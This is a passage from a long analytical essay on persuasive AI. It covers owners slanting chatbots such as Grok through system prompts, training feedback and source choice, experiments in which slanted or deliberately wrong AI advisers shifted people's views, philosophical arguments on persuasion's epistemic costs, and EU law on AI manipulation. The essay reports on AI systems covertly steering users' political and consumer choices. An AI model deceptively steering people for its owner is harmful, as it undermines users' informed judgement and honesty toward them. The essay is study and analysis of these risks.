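The New York Times made the most systematic test of these changes. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives the example of a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose with the May prompt, but with a July prompt it said that the left was associated with more incidents. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon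 Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The prompt therefore caused much of the slant, but it was an imprecise way to steer the answers.

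### The owner's levers

A client who hires an AI agent can usually change only its instructions and the documents it works from, while the developer controls everything in the table.

| Lever | What an owner can do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or leave out texts | Very little, unless the owner publishes the data |
| Feedback on answers | Reward the answers it prefers | Only whether answers change between versions |
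| System prompt | Say what to stress or avoid | The prompt, if published, and answers with and without it |
| Choice of sources | Favour or block websites in searches | The sources cited, but not those left out |
| Refusals | Decline some requests and accept others | Responses to matching requests from each side |

Musk publicly tried the first of these methods in June 2025, when he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Outsiders don't know which replies, if any, xAI used.

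Feedback during post-training can bias a chatbot and leave even less evidence. People or other models score the chatbot's draft answers, and it learns to produce more of whatever scores well. If the scorers marked down criticism of the owner, the chatbot would become more favorable to the owner without any written instruction that a journalist could discover.

An owner can also slant a chatbot without making it say anything false, by choosing which sources it searches. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments with a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker, both built from GPT-5.1. The researchers limited each one's web searches to news sites of its leaning and gave it matching instructions. A user could check every citation from such a chatbot and still miss stories reported by the other side's news sites.

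xAI's decision to publish its prompts made the New York Times test possible, and most of what the public knows about Grok depends on this kind of openness. It has limits. In October 2026, the research group Convovo sent questions to Grok through its API, the interface that businesses use, without a system prompt of its own. Each request still contained about 1,240 extra tokens (word fragments), roughly 900 words of English, which the researchers could neither read nor remove. They may have been routine technical instructions.

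### Whether slanted assistants change minds

Nobody has measured whether Grok's readers changed their views. The experiments on slanted assistants suggest that some would, at least on subjects they raised themselves.

An early study is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Jakesch and colleagues. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set to suggest text for one side. The posts these people wrote leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a later survey. The assistant only suggested the next few words and never argued with anyone, so people may have seen the resulting opinion as their own.

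In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither, then gave opinions on obscure policies and divided a city budget. Those given a slanted chatbot moved towards its side, even when it was not their own party's. Because the subjects were obscure, the result is weak evidence of how people would respond on abortion or immigration, where they already have firm views.

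A chatbot may also influence people without anyone instructing it to. Potter and colleagues (2024) had American voters discuss the presidential candidates with ordinary chatbots for five exchanges. Joe Biden, then still the Democratic candidate, saw his lead over Trump grow from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) cites this as a shift of 3.9 percentage points, which means about two voters in a hundred changed sides.

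People may change their opinions after talking to a chatbot because they learned something, so a change alone is not evidence of a slant. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible standard by comparing what people think after talking with six language models with the results of deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material and discuss it together. The changes were related, but deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chatbots did not. If a chatbot regularly moved its users away from the views people reach through deliberation, that would be a reason to suspect its owner of slanting it.

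Judging by these results, Velez and colleagues' social-media pilot is probably a fair guide to what an owner can achieve when users bring up a subject, and the much smaller effect on basic income is probably a fair guide to what an owner can achieve when they mostly do not. A clumsy owner may do worse, because a reputation for bias makes a chatbot less persuasive even when it is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive although it was instructed to argue truthfully for the view of most academic economists. Rivals and politicians can give a chatbot this reputation whether or not it is biased.

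### Political lean in other companies' models

Grok is unusual because its owner announced what he wanted to change, but other models also have political leanings. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, notes that chatbots have historically leaned liberal.

Two leading models gave very different voting recommendations in Convovo's test, which covered 479 races for Congress and state governor in the 2026 American elections. The researchers asked each model three times whom to vote for in each race, told it not to hedge, and let it search the web. The counts below come from 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

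| Response | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

Of the answers that picked one of the two main parties, 97% of GPT's were for Democrats and 92% of Grok's were for Republicans. But the lean depends heavily on how people ask. When the researchers switched off web search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races, while GPT did so in 43. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, so the lean matters most for businesses that build on the API, such as a newspaper making a voter guide. Not every chatbot refuses, though. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates.

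The same model family can look partisan in one test and neutral in another. The company Vetto tested political neutrality in simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which another model played a user who pressed the chatbot to take sides. Grok 4.3 stayed neutral in 72% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 57% and GPT-5.5 in 34%. A panel of AI models judged the conversations, and Vetto admits that such judges may have political leanings.

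Developers have published tests as well. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it, and checked whether each model helped equally well with both. A Claude model graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

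These scores are compatible with Convovo's results, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party whenever it has to choose. Averages can also hide differences between issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may be liberal overall and conservative on climate change. An owner who cared about one issue, such as the regulation of AI, could slant the model's answers on that issue, and the model could still score well on a test of a hundred others.

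None of these tests can show whether anyone intended a model's lean. It may come from the model's training texts, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or the websites it finds in a search. In xAI's case there are dated instructions and public promises from the owner, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone ordered the lean measured in OpenAI's models. This difference matters for assigning blame, though a voter who follows the advice is influenced either way.

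### When a government defines neutrality

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models should not favour.

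Critics object that a state becomes a principal itself when it decides what counts as neutral and pays developers who comply. The order's example supports them, since it singles out one side's ideas, which a neutral rule would hardly do. In the order's defence, any buyer may specify what it wants, the rule covers only federal purchases, and developers can comply partly by disclosing system prompts and test results. That disclosure would help outsiders whatever their politics. But a developer has little reason to train one model for the government and another for everyone else, so the government's preferences could reach the public too. Brookings warns that political pressure to make chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in them. State influence over developers goes further in China, and *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* reports state-aligned bias in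 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The argument continued in December 2026. Zimmermann (2026), in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, reports a speech in which Vice President JD Vance called such bias a threat to free speech. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had left out Musk, the one owner "caught doing it". Vance and Molloy could each cite some of Convovo's figures in support.

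### The supplier's advantage

If every company and campaign could hire an equally good persuasive agent, their efforts might partly cancel out. But the agents' suppliers would still decide which positions the agents will argue for and how well they argue.

Suppose two campaigns each buy 100,000 conversations from the same developer, and each agent normally converts 2% of the people it talks to. If the developer makes one side's agent slightly worse, so that it converts 1.8%, that side gains 1,800 votes while its opponent gains 2,000. Neither campaign would have much reason to complain, because both agents work. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need to compare about 73,000 conversations on each side and know how each person voted.

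At least one model already argues more persuasively for one political side than the other, although no one has shown that a developer intended this. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude moved people more than twice as far when it argued for the more Democratic position as when it argued against it. A refusal would be easier to notice than a weak argument but could matter more, because a side that every supplier refused could not buy an agent at any price. However, the models in that experiment almost never refused.

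Competition limits this power. A campaign that distrusts one developer can switch to another, or train an open-weight model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama. The leading suppliers' models even lean in opposite directions on the choice between Democrats and Republicans. Competition would help much less on questions on which the suppliers want the same thing, such as lighter regulation of AI or cheaper electricity for data centres. They would then resemble Gentzkow and Kamenica's two firms, which both want the consumer to think well of the products.

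## Whether a convincing argument would still be evidence

Most people cannot work out for themselves whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment or whether a new vaccine is safe. They rely on arguments, and treat a convincing one as evidence for its conclusion. This works as long as true claims get convincing arguments more often than false ones do. Persuasive AI could make a convincing argument weaker evidence of truth, even for people who never talk to a chatbot, because they read articles and hear speeches that AI helped to write.

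### Persuasive AI that is not truthful

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), by the Cambridge philosopher Ari Deller, starts from the predictions that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that it may well not be reliably truthful. In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on the paper, McKenna (2026) explains why Deller expects persuasiveness to outpace truthfulness even if developers have no bad intentions. A developer can train a model to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them. Training it to be truthful requires someone who can recognise the right answer, and on more and more questions nobody will know enough to do so.

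A model trained this way could make a persuasive case for almost any conclusion. Deller calls an argument infelicitous if its conclusion is false or if it gives no good reason to believe the conclusion. Once a large share of the persuasive arguments in circulation are infelicitous, an argument's persuasiveness is no longer a sign that it is good. Anybody who knows this has what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, if a jumper in a shop looks red and you learn that the shop has red lighting, you lose your reason for thinking the jumper is red, although it may still be red.

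Deller compares this to testing diamonds. Jewellers could once recognise a diamond by how well it conducted heat. In the 1990s, manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a stone that passes the same test. A jeweller who knows about moissanite can no longer rely on the test, even when the stone is a diamond. Deller argues that someone persuaded of a truth by an AI-written argument would likewise not know it to be true. This goes beyond the old sceptical point that we might always be mistaken, because it depends on fakes being common, and the test would still have been useful if there were only a few fake stones.

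An example with invented figures shows how much weaker a convincing argument could become as evidence. Suppose that true claims get a convincing case 80% of the time and false claims 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, someone who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false should be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80% sure of it after meeting a convincing case. If AI raises the figure for false claims to 78%, she should be only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.78), or about 51%, sure. To reach 80% again, she would need about 55 independent convincing arguments, and arguments from the same few AI models would hardly be independent.

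| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that get a convincing case | 80% | 80% |
| False claims that get a convincing case | 20% | 78% |
| How sure she should be after meeting a convincing case | 80% | 51% |
| How sure she should be after looking for one and finding none | 20% | 48% |
| Yes-or-no questions with a convincing case on both sides | 16% | 62% |

(The last row assumes that one side's chance of a convincing case doesn't depend on the other's.)

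She now has two bad options. Suppose she hears a hundred claims, about half of them true. Believing every claim that gets a convincing case used to leave her with 40 true beliefs and 10 false ones, but now it leaves her with 40 true and 39 false. If she stops trusting arguments altogether, she avoids the 39 false beliefs but loses the 40 true ones, along with one of the main ways people learn from those who know more. Deller uses this dilemma to answer an objection based on epistemic vigilance, the habit of looking for reasons to doubt. Either vigilant people still find AI's arguments persuasive, and the problem remains, or they become so suspicious that they reject good arguments too. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also predicts more motivated reasoning, since anyone who wants to believe something could always get a good case for it.

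The evidence is stronger for Deller's second prediction than for the first. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters, well short of the first prediction's "far more persuasive than humans". The second prediction has more support because the training and instructions that made chatbots more persuasive mostly made them less accurate, and listeners did not notice. Nobody has measured how often false claims are backed by a convincing case in public debate, so the 78% only illustrates the argument.

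### Too many arguments and too few suppliers

McKenna agrees with Deller about the damage but expects it to come from the quantity of arguments. AI would only have to argue about as well as a good human writer. Because it costs almost nothing to use, people on every side of every question could use it, and readers would face far more arguments than they could examine. The market for moissanite illustrates this better than it illustrates Deller's own conclusion, because moissanite ruined the test by being plentiful and just good enough to pass.

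A calculation supports McKenna. Suppose that any one argument for a false claim has a 20% chance of convincing a reader. If an advocate can make seven different arguments, the chance that at least one of them works rises to 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%, although no single argument is more convincing. True claims, at 80% per argument, would almost always succeed. A reader who began undecided and knew only that some argument had convinced her should then be about 56% sure that the claim was true. If she read all seven, she could still tell true claims from false ones, because most arguments for the false ones would fail. But few people have time to read seven articles about the pension age, and an agent that learns which argument suits which reader would show her only the one likely to work.

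McKenna also asks why professors don't cause the same problem. They argue persuasively for conclusions that contradict one another, so many of their arguments must be infelicitous, yet people still learn from them. McKenna suggests that Deller's best answer is that persuasive human arguments are scarce because they take time and effort to produce. Scarcity may be only part of the answer. Professors also have reputations to lose and colleagues who correct them, while an AI that argues for a client under a new name each week has neither.

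The quality of public debate also depends on which arguments reach people. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025) calls the supply of arguments a "marketplace of arguments". Most public questions have good arguments on several sides, and since nobody can think of them all, people rely on newspapers, think tanks and universities for a fair sample. McKenna compares AI persuaders to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught rhetoric for money and, in the popular caricature, would argue for anything. The "arguer for hire" has long existed, but a company that runs an AI model can create large numbers of them in minutes. Only a few companies can build the leading models, so a few powerful actors could decide what mix of arguments everyone else hears.

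Suppose residents' groups publish ten articles for a new runway and ten against it, and the airport's AI agent then publishes a thousand more in favour. Even if all thousand were honest and well reasoned, people would get a badly distorted idea of how the arguments balance. McKenna rejects the complaint that it is irrational to let an AI change your mind, since someone who responds to good reasons from a chatbot is doing what a rational person should. The problem is that the arguments she receives are a skewed selection, and she can't detect that by examining them one at a time.

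In 2023, Burtell and Woodside described the extreme case, in which machines hold most of society's persuasive power and human beliefs might come to depend on the few people who administer them. McKenna's account makes this outcome look a little too easy, because a campaign doesn't have to build a model to use one. Ace Parsi's campaign rented its agents, and others could use open-weight models. With many clients, the mix of arguments would mostly depend on their budgets, so opponents of the runway would benefit only if they had some money.

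### Less practice and fewer ideas

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026; summary carried by the Social Science Research Council) describes three ways in which AI could leave societies less able to find out what is true. They are persuasion, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. Yang and colleagues think the three probably reinforce one another. A student who lets an assistant weigh arguments for her gets less practice in weighing them, which could make her easier to persuade. If she then publishes the assistant's opinion as her own, a later model may learn from it, and one system's opinion starts to look like a consensus.

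*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies the idea of offloading to opinions. People offload a belief when they hold it mainly because an AI endorsed it, or keep it because the AI keeps affirming it. This takes no persuasive skill, so whoever controlled the assistant would barely need to argue to influence what people believe.

There is less evidence of lasting harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working without it. This effect on tasks doesn't show that citizens lose the ability to judge a tax policy. McKenna considers a similar worry, drawn from John Stuart Mill, who held that people who can't state the other side's reasons don't really understand their own. McKenna is unsure about it because nobody has explained step by step why people would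 stop arguing just because a machine can summarise the debate.

### The optimists' case

The best evidence for optimism is a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 then answered those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the fall was still there two months later. It lasted better than most of the effects on policy opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, even though many people had assumed that facts would not change believers' minds.

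Follow-up work suggests that the facts are the cause. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* extends the result to other poorly supported beliefs, and finds no sign that the AI was less persuasive when the researchers called it an expert, which implied that it was human. A human with the same facts might do just as well, but hardly anyone can recall the melting point of steel and the history of a particular building on demand. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) lists a November 2025 study in which short conversations with AI also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

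The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls this kind of result good news because the models persuade as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. They have no special words that bypass people's judgment. If people respond to evidence, whoever has the better evidence ought to have an advantage.

The experiments have limits. Belief fell by 20%, which left many believers less sure but did not convert them. The researchers also chose the target and wanted the AI to tell the truth, which a paying client may not. Well-known conspiracy theories are unusually easy to answer because investigators have often spent years collecting evidence against them, whereas a chatbot arguing about next year's budget has no such record to draw on.

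Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that advanced AI could aid human judgement, but they also warn that important social values may be fragile in the face of AI-shaped propaganda. Societies might therefore have to take deliberate steps to preserve the conditions for reflection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman imagines trusted AI advisers, which he nicknames "HonestGPT", and considers what they might have changed in the COVID-19 pandemic. A local official in Wuhan who feared blame for raising the alarm could have cited the adviser in their own defence. American leaders could have learned at once that their health agency was blocking other laboratories' tests. A politician who turned down early spending on vaccines would have looked much worse to voters, because everybody would have known what the adviser recommended.

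The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that politics is about power as well as knowledge, so a politician who benefits from a delay could ask the adviser how to arrange one. He also doubts that people would trust even an adviser with an excellent record. Shulman answers that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so better advice is possible, and that much of the benefit would come from leaders who already have power and want to use it well. His answer addresses whether good advice is possible better than whether rivals would use it against each other.

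Shulman's proposal would avoid Deller's problem, because listeners would rely on the adviser's track record rather than its argument. If an adviser has been right about 95% of a fair sample of similar questions, its word alone should take a listener from 50% to 95% confidence, however dull its explanation. But the sample can include only questions whose answers somebody could check. This limitation underlies the assistant test in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Shulman accepts that trust would need proof, since you would have reason to wonder about ChatGPT's honesty if you asked it how to regulate OpenAI and it recommended a rule that suits OpenAI. He wants people to develop ways to verify and test an AI's honesty before such advice becomes influential.

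A more modest version would have AI help citizens argue with each other. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this, but warns that the same abilities make it tempting for whoever runs the system to steer people towards a conclusion. The safeguards it proposes include offering several options instead of one recommendation and keeping AI help optional.

### Whether distrust is the greater danger

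Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, worries more about the other half of Deller's dilemma. He expects AI persuasion to have little effect on elections but thinks that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media could erode people's remaining trust in them. People in many countries already dislike such uses and expect them to make these institutions worse. If voters come to think that politicians rig elections with AI, their trust may fall even if this hardly ever happens. Simon adds that elected leaders who ignore the law are a bigger threat than either AI persuasion or careless AI use.

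An honest campaign could have this effect too. McKenna imagines a health service that uses AI chatbots to encourage vaccination. People who doubt the vaccine will see this as propaganda, and each such dispute will make some of them more suspicious of the technology in general. Agreeing that AI may argue only for what is true wouldn't help, because the two sides disagree about what is true.

de Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. This is useful if they mainly criticize the bad arguments. If they become equally critical of all arguments, a person who once believed 40 truths and 10 falsehoods might believe 20 truths and 5 falsehoods. They would know half as much, and a fifth of their beliefs would still be false. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning of bias weakened even truthful arguments,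 which gives some reason to expect this outcome.

Simon doesn't measure how much trust any institution has lost because of AI, and trust was falling in many countries before chatbots existed. His argument is strongest as a warning against exaggeration, because telling people that AI can talk anyone into anything gives them a reason to dismiss whatever they don't want to hear.

### Checking and the advantage of truth

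The pessimists and optimists mostly disagree about whether people learn which AI to trust, and whether it is easier to persuade them of the truth than of a falsehood. Experiments can measure both, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested them. In the first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first two experiments. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, in some versions, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

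The table gives the share of students who switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

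Students who learned the correct answers trusted the reliable AI more than the other. Students who didn't learn them trusted the two about equally (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Trust began high and fell only when students saw mistakes. Even after four mistakes in a row, the AI could still persuade most of the students who were unsure. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

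The AI was more persuasive when it was right only on questions where students already had firm opinions. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, about a question on which students felt confident, the AI won over 84% of those it disagreed with when its answer was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the experiment with feedback, on the questions students felt least sure about, it won over 76% when right and 82% when wrong, which is no real difference. These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation. For a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, a listener who is convinced should be about 60% confident in the first case and still only about 50% confident in the second, so the AI's arguments were least informative where students most needed them.

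This was a hard test because Jones and colleagues chose questions that students got wrong about half the time, the conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute, and students were told not to look anything up. Someone at home can open another website. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and on many public questions they never get the feedback that protected some of the students. A voter who gets the wrong closing time for a polling station finds out the same evening, while someone persuaded that a tax cut will pay for itself may wait five years and then hear economists disagree about whether it did.

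People may get no feedback at all on moral questions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, 2026) found that an AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. People can apparently recognise some poor arguments, but an AI that avoids those would be little more persuasive for having a sound one.

If a party publishes a false figure, one journalist can check it and correct it for thousands of readers, provided they still trust the journalist. This doesn't work for claims an agent makes in private conversations. Comparing answers from rival companies' AI systems may help with those. Shulman suggests this when he imagines that an honest Grok would also advise conservatives to take the vaccine. GPT and Grok recommended opposite parties in most of their answers to Convovo's voting questions, so their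 agreement about a vaccine would be better evidence than a persuasive argument from either one.

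## What the law forbids

The European Union has the most direct rule against manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has banned certain kinds since 2 February 2025, whoever the system works for.

### The European ban on manipulation

A company breaks this rule only if its AI system meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
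- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice, hardly matter for a chatbot that writes text. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence, and deceptive techniques as those that undermine a person's choice in ways the person does not notice or cannot resist. If a developer has warned users that its model sometimes invents things, the Commission does not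 count such errors as deception.

Legal writers disagree about whether a regulator must prove that somebody meant to manipulate. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that the first draft required intent and covered only subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The European Parliament widened that draft. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the word "purposefully" still implies that a regulator must prove a manipulative purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule as covering unintended manipulation too, a reading that fits the phrase "or the effect" better. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding, so the courts will have to decide.

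The distortion must also go beyond what the Commission calls "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises this as influence that works openly, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. An appeal to emotion can count as lawful persuasion if it is open and accurate.

A developer cannot avoid responsibility simply by blaming its client. In the guidelines, the European Commission expects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation and to forbid such uses in its contracts. Open-source models are not exempt from the ban. Developers and clients that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because these fines are the highest in the Act.

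### Three persuaders under the ban

The table applies the conditions to a shopping assistant that hides its sponsorship, a labelled advertisement below a chatbot's answer, and an assistant that quietly argues for its owner's politics. No court has ruled on cases like these, so the entries are estimates.

| Condition | Hidden sponsorship | Labelled advertisement | Hidden politics |
|---|---|---|---|
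| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | No | Probably |
| Ability to decide appreciably impaired | Probably | No | Doubtful |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Often | Sometimes, as with any advertising | Rarely |
| Significant harm | Not from a book, perhaps from a pension | Unlikely | Not of a kind the guidelines list |
| Covered by the ban | Only if the stakes are high | No | Probably not |

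In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, the hidden steering changed about 41% of choices. Suppose a real shop did this to a million customers, and each changed choice left the customer with a book worth €2 less to them. The total loss would be €820,000, but no customer would lose more than €2. Regulators can consider how many people a practice affects, but the shop would probably escape the ban because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on individuals must still be significant in each case.

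The same sales method could break the law if the product were a pension. Suppose a saver pays in €200 a month for thirty years, and the assistant recommends a fund that grows by 4% a year after fees when a cheaper one would have grown by 5%. The saver ends up with about €139,000 instead of €166,000. A loss of €27,000 is much easier to call significant, and under the guidelines it also matters how long a harm lasts and whether it can be undone. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant's technique plausibly caused the choice, and it might have to wait decades for a complaint.

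Labelled advertising is the easiest case. The Commission considers AI-personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative" if it does not use the forbidden techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. Salvi and colleagues' labelled assistant falls between ordinary labelled advertising and hidden sponsorship, because it disclosed the promotion but made the other books sound dull. A regulator might or might not call that manipulative, but the harm from a book would again be too small for the ban to apply.

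The political assistant would probably escape the ban even if its technique were plainly deceptive. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm, and a changed vote is none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum cites political targeting as a practice that could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm. Politics is partly within the ban, since the guidelines also cover techniques that influence how people form opinions, and unlabelled deepfakes about public affairs might qualify. But a regulator would have to link the assistant's remarks to a recognised harm, and the hidden remarks in Velez and colleagues' experiment changed few people's answers, if any.

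A superpersuasive agent would be easier to catch if it persuaded people to hand over their savings, because the harm would be obvious, but the harm condition would be as hard to meet as it is now if the agent won an election.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

National authorities enforce the ban, but according to the law firm CMS, they could not penalise breaches before 2 August 2025. By early December 2026, none appears to have announced a fine for AI manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). The lack of fines is only weak evidence that companies are complying, because the authorities are new, the threshold is high, and someone a chatbot manipulates in a private conversation may not know there is anything to report.

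The EU amended the Act in July 2026, keeping the manipulation ban and adding bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the new bans took effect on 2 December. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

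The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Inspection could matter more than the fines, because outsiders cannot see how a developer trained a model.

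### Other European rules

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm COBALT confirms that the amendment did not delay this duty, which began on 2 August 2026. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Neither duty requires developers to tell users who is paying for the chatbot or what instructions it has, so all three assistants in the table could comply and still sell exactly as before.

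The Act classes AI systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as "high-risk". This includes a campaign's persuasive agent but not software that only helps to organise the campaign. An ordinary assistant would fall outside the category unless a regulator could show that its owner intended it to influence votes. Developers must assess a high-risk system's risks, document how it works, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties do not limit how persuasive a system can be. The 2026 amendment postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027.

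The EU's regulation on political advertising, which mostly took effect in October 2025, covers messages by or for political actors, as well as messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. Political advertisements need a label that identifies the sponsor, and sponsors based outside the EU may not pay for them in the three months before a vote. The regulation also covers messages that an organisation produces in-house, so it might apply to the owner of an AI assistant who secretly instructs it to argue for a new law. If so, the hidden campaign would be illegal even without proof of harm, although someone would have to discover it before the law could be enforced.

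The regulation also forbids online political advertisers from using sensitive data, including data about political opinions, to profile people for targeting. This may prevent a campaign from using past chats to choose whom its agent contacts. It would do less to weaken the agent's arguments, since personal data made arguments only slightly more persuasive in the *Levers* study. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by no longer running political ads in the EU, so campaigns lost two of the easiest ways to find people willing to talk.

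For the shopping assistant, ordinary consumer law is more useful than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to change what they buy. A trader can break this rule by hiding a commercial purpose, or by presenting correct facts in a way that deceives overall. A rule added in 2019 forbids undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results. Regulators do not have to prove intent or significant harm. The bookshop's secret promotion would therefore probably be illegal in the EU, although Article 5 of the AI Act does not forbid it.

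The directive's usual test is how an average consumer would react. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, this test is poorly suited to an AI that writes a different message for each person. A sentence that would not persuade most shoppers might persuade a particular man who was recently widowed.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the proposal's ban on online interfaces designed or run in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A similar ban already covers online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The proposal would also protect people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune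 or circumstance. A trader that was reasonably certain of such a person's vulnerability could not use profiling to charge them a harmful personalised price. The florist in Calo's example would probably argue that a quarrel with a spouse is not serious enough to qualify.

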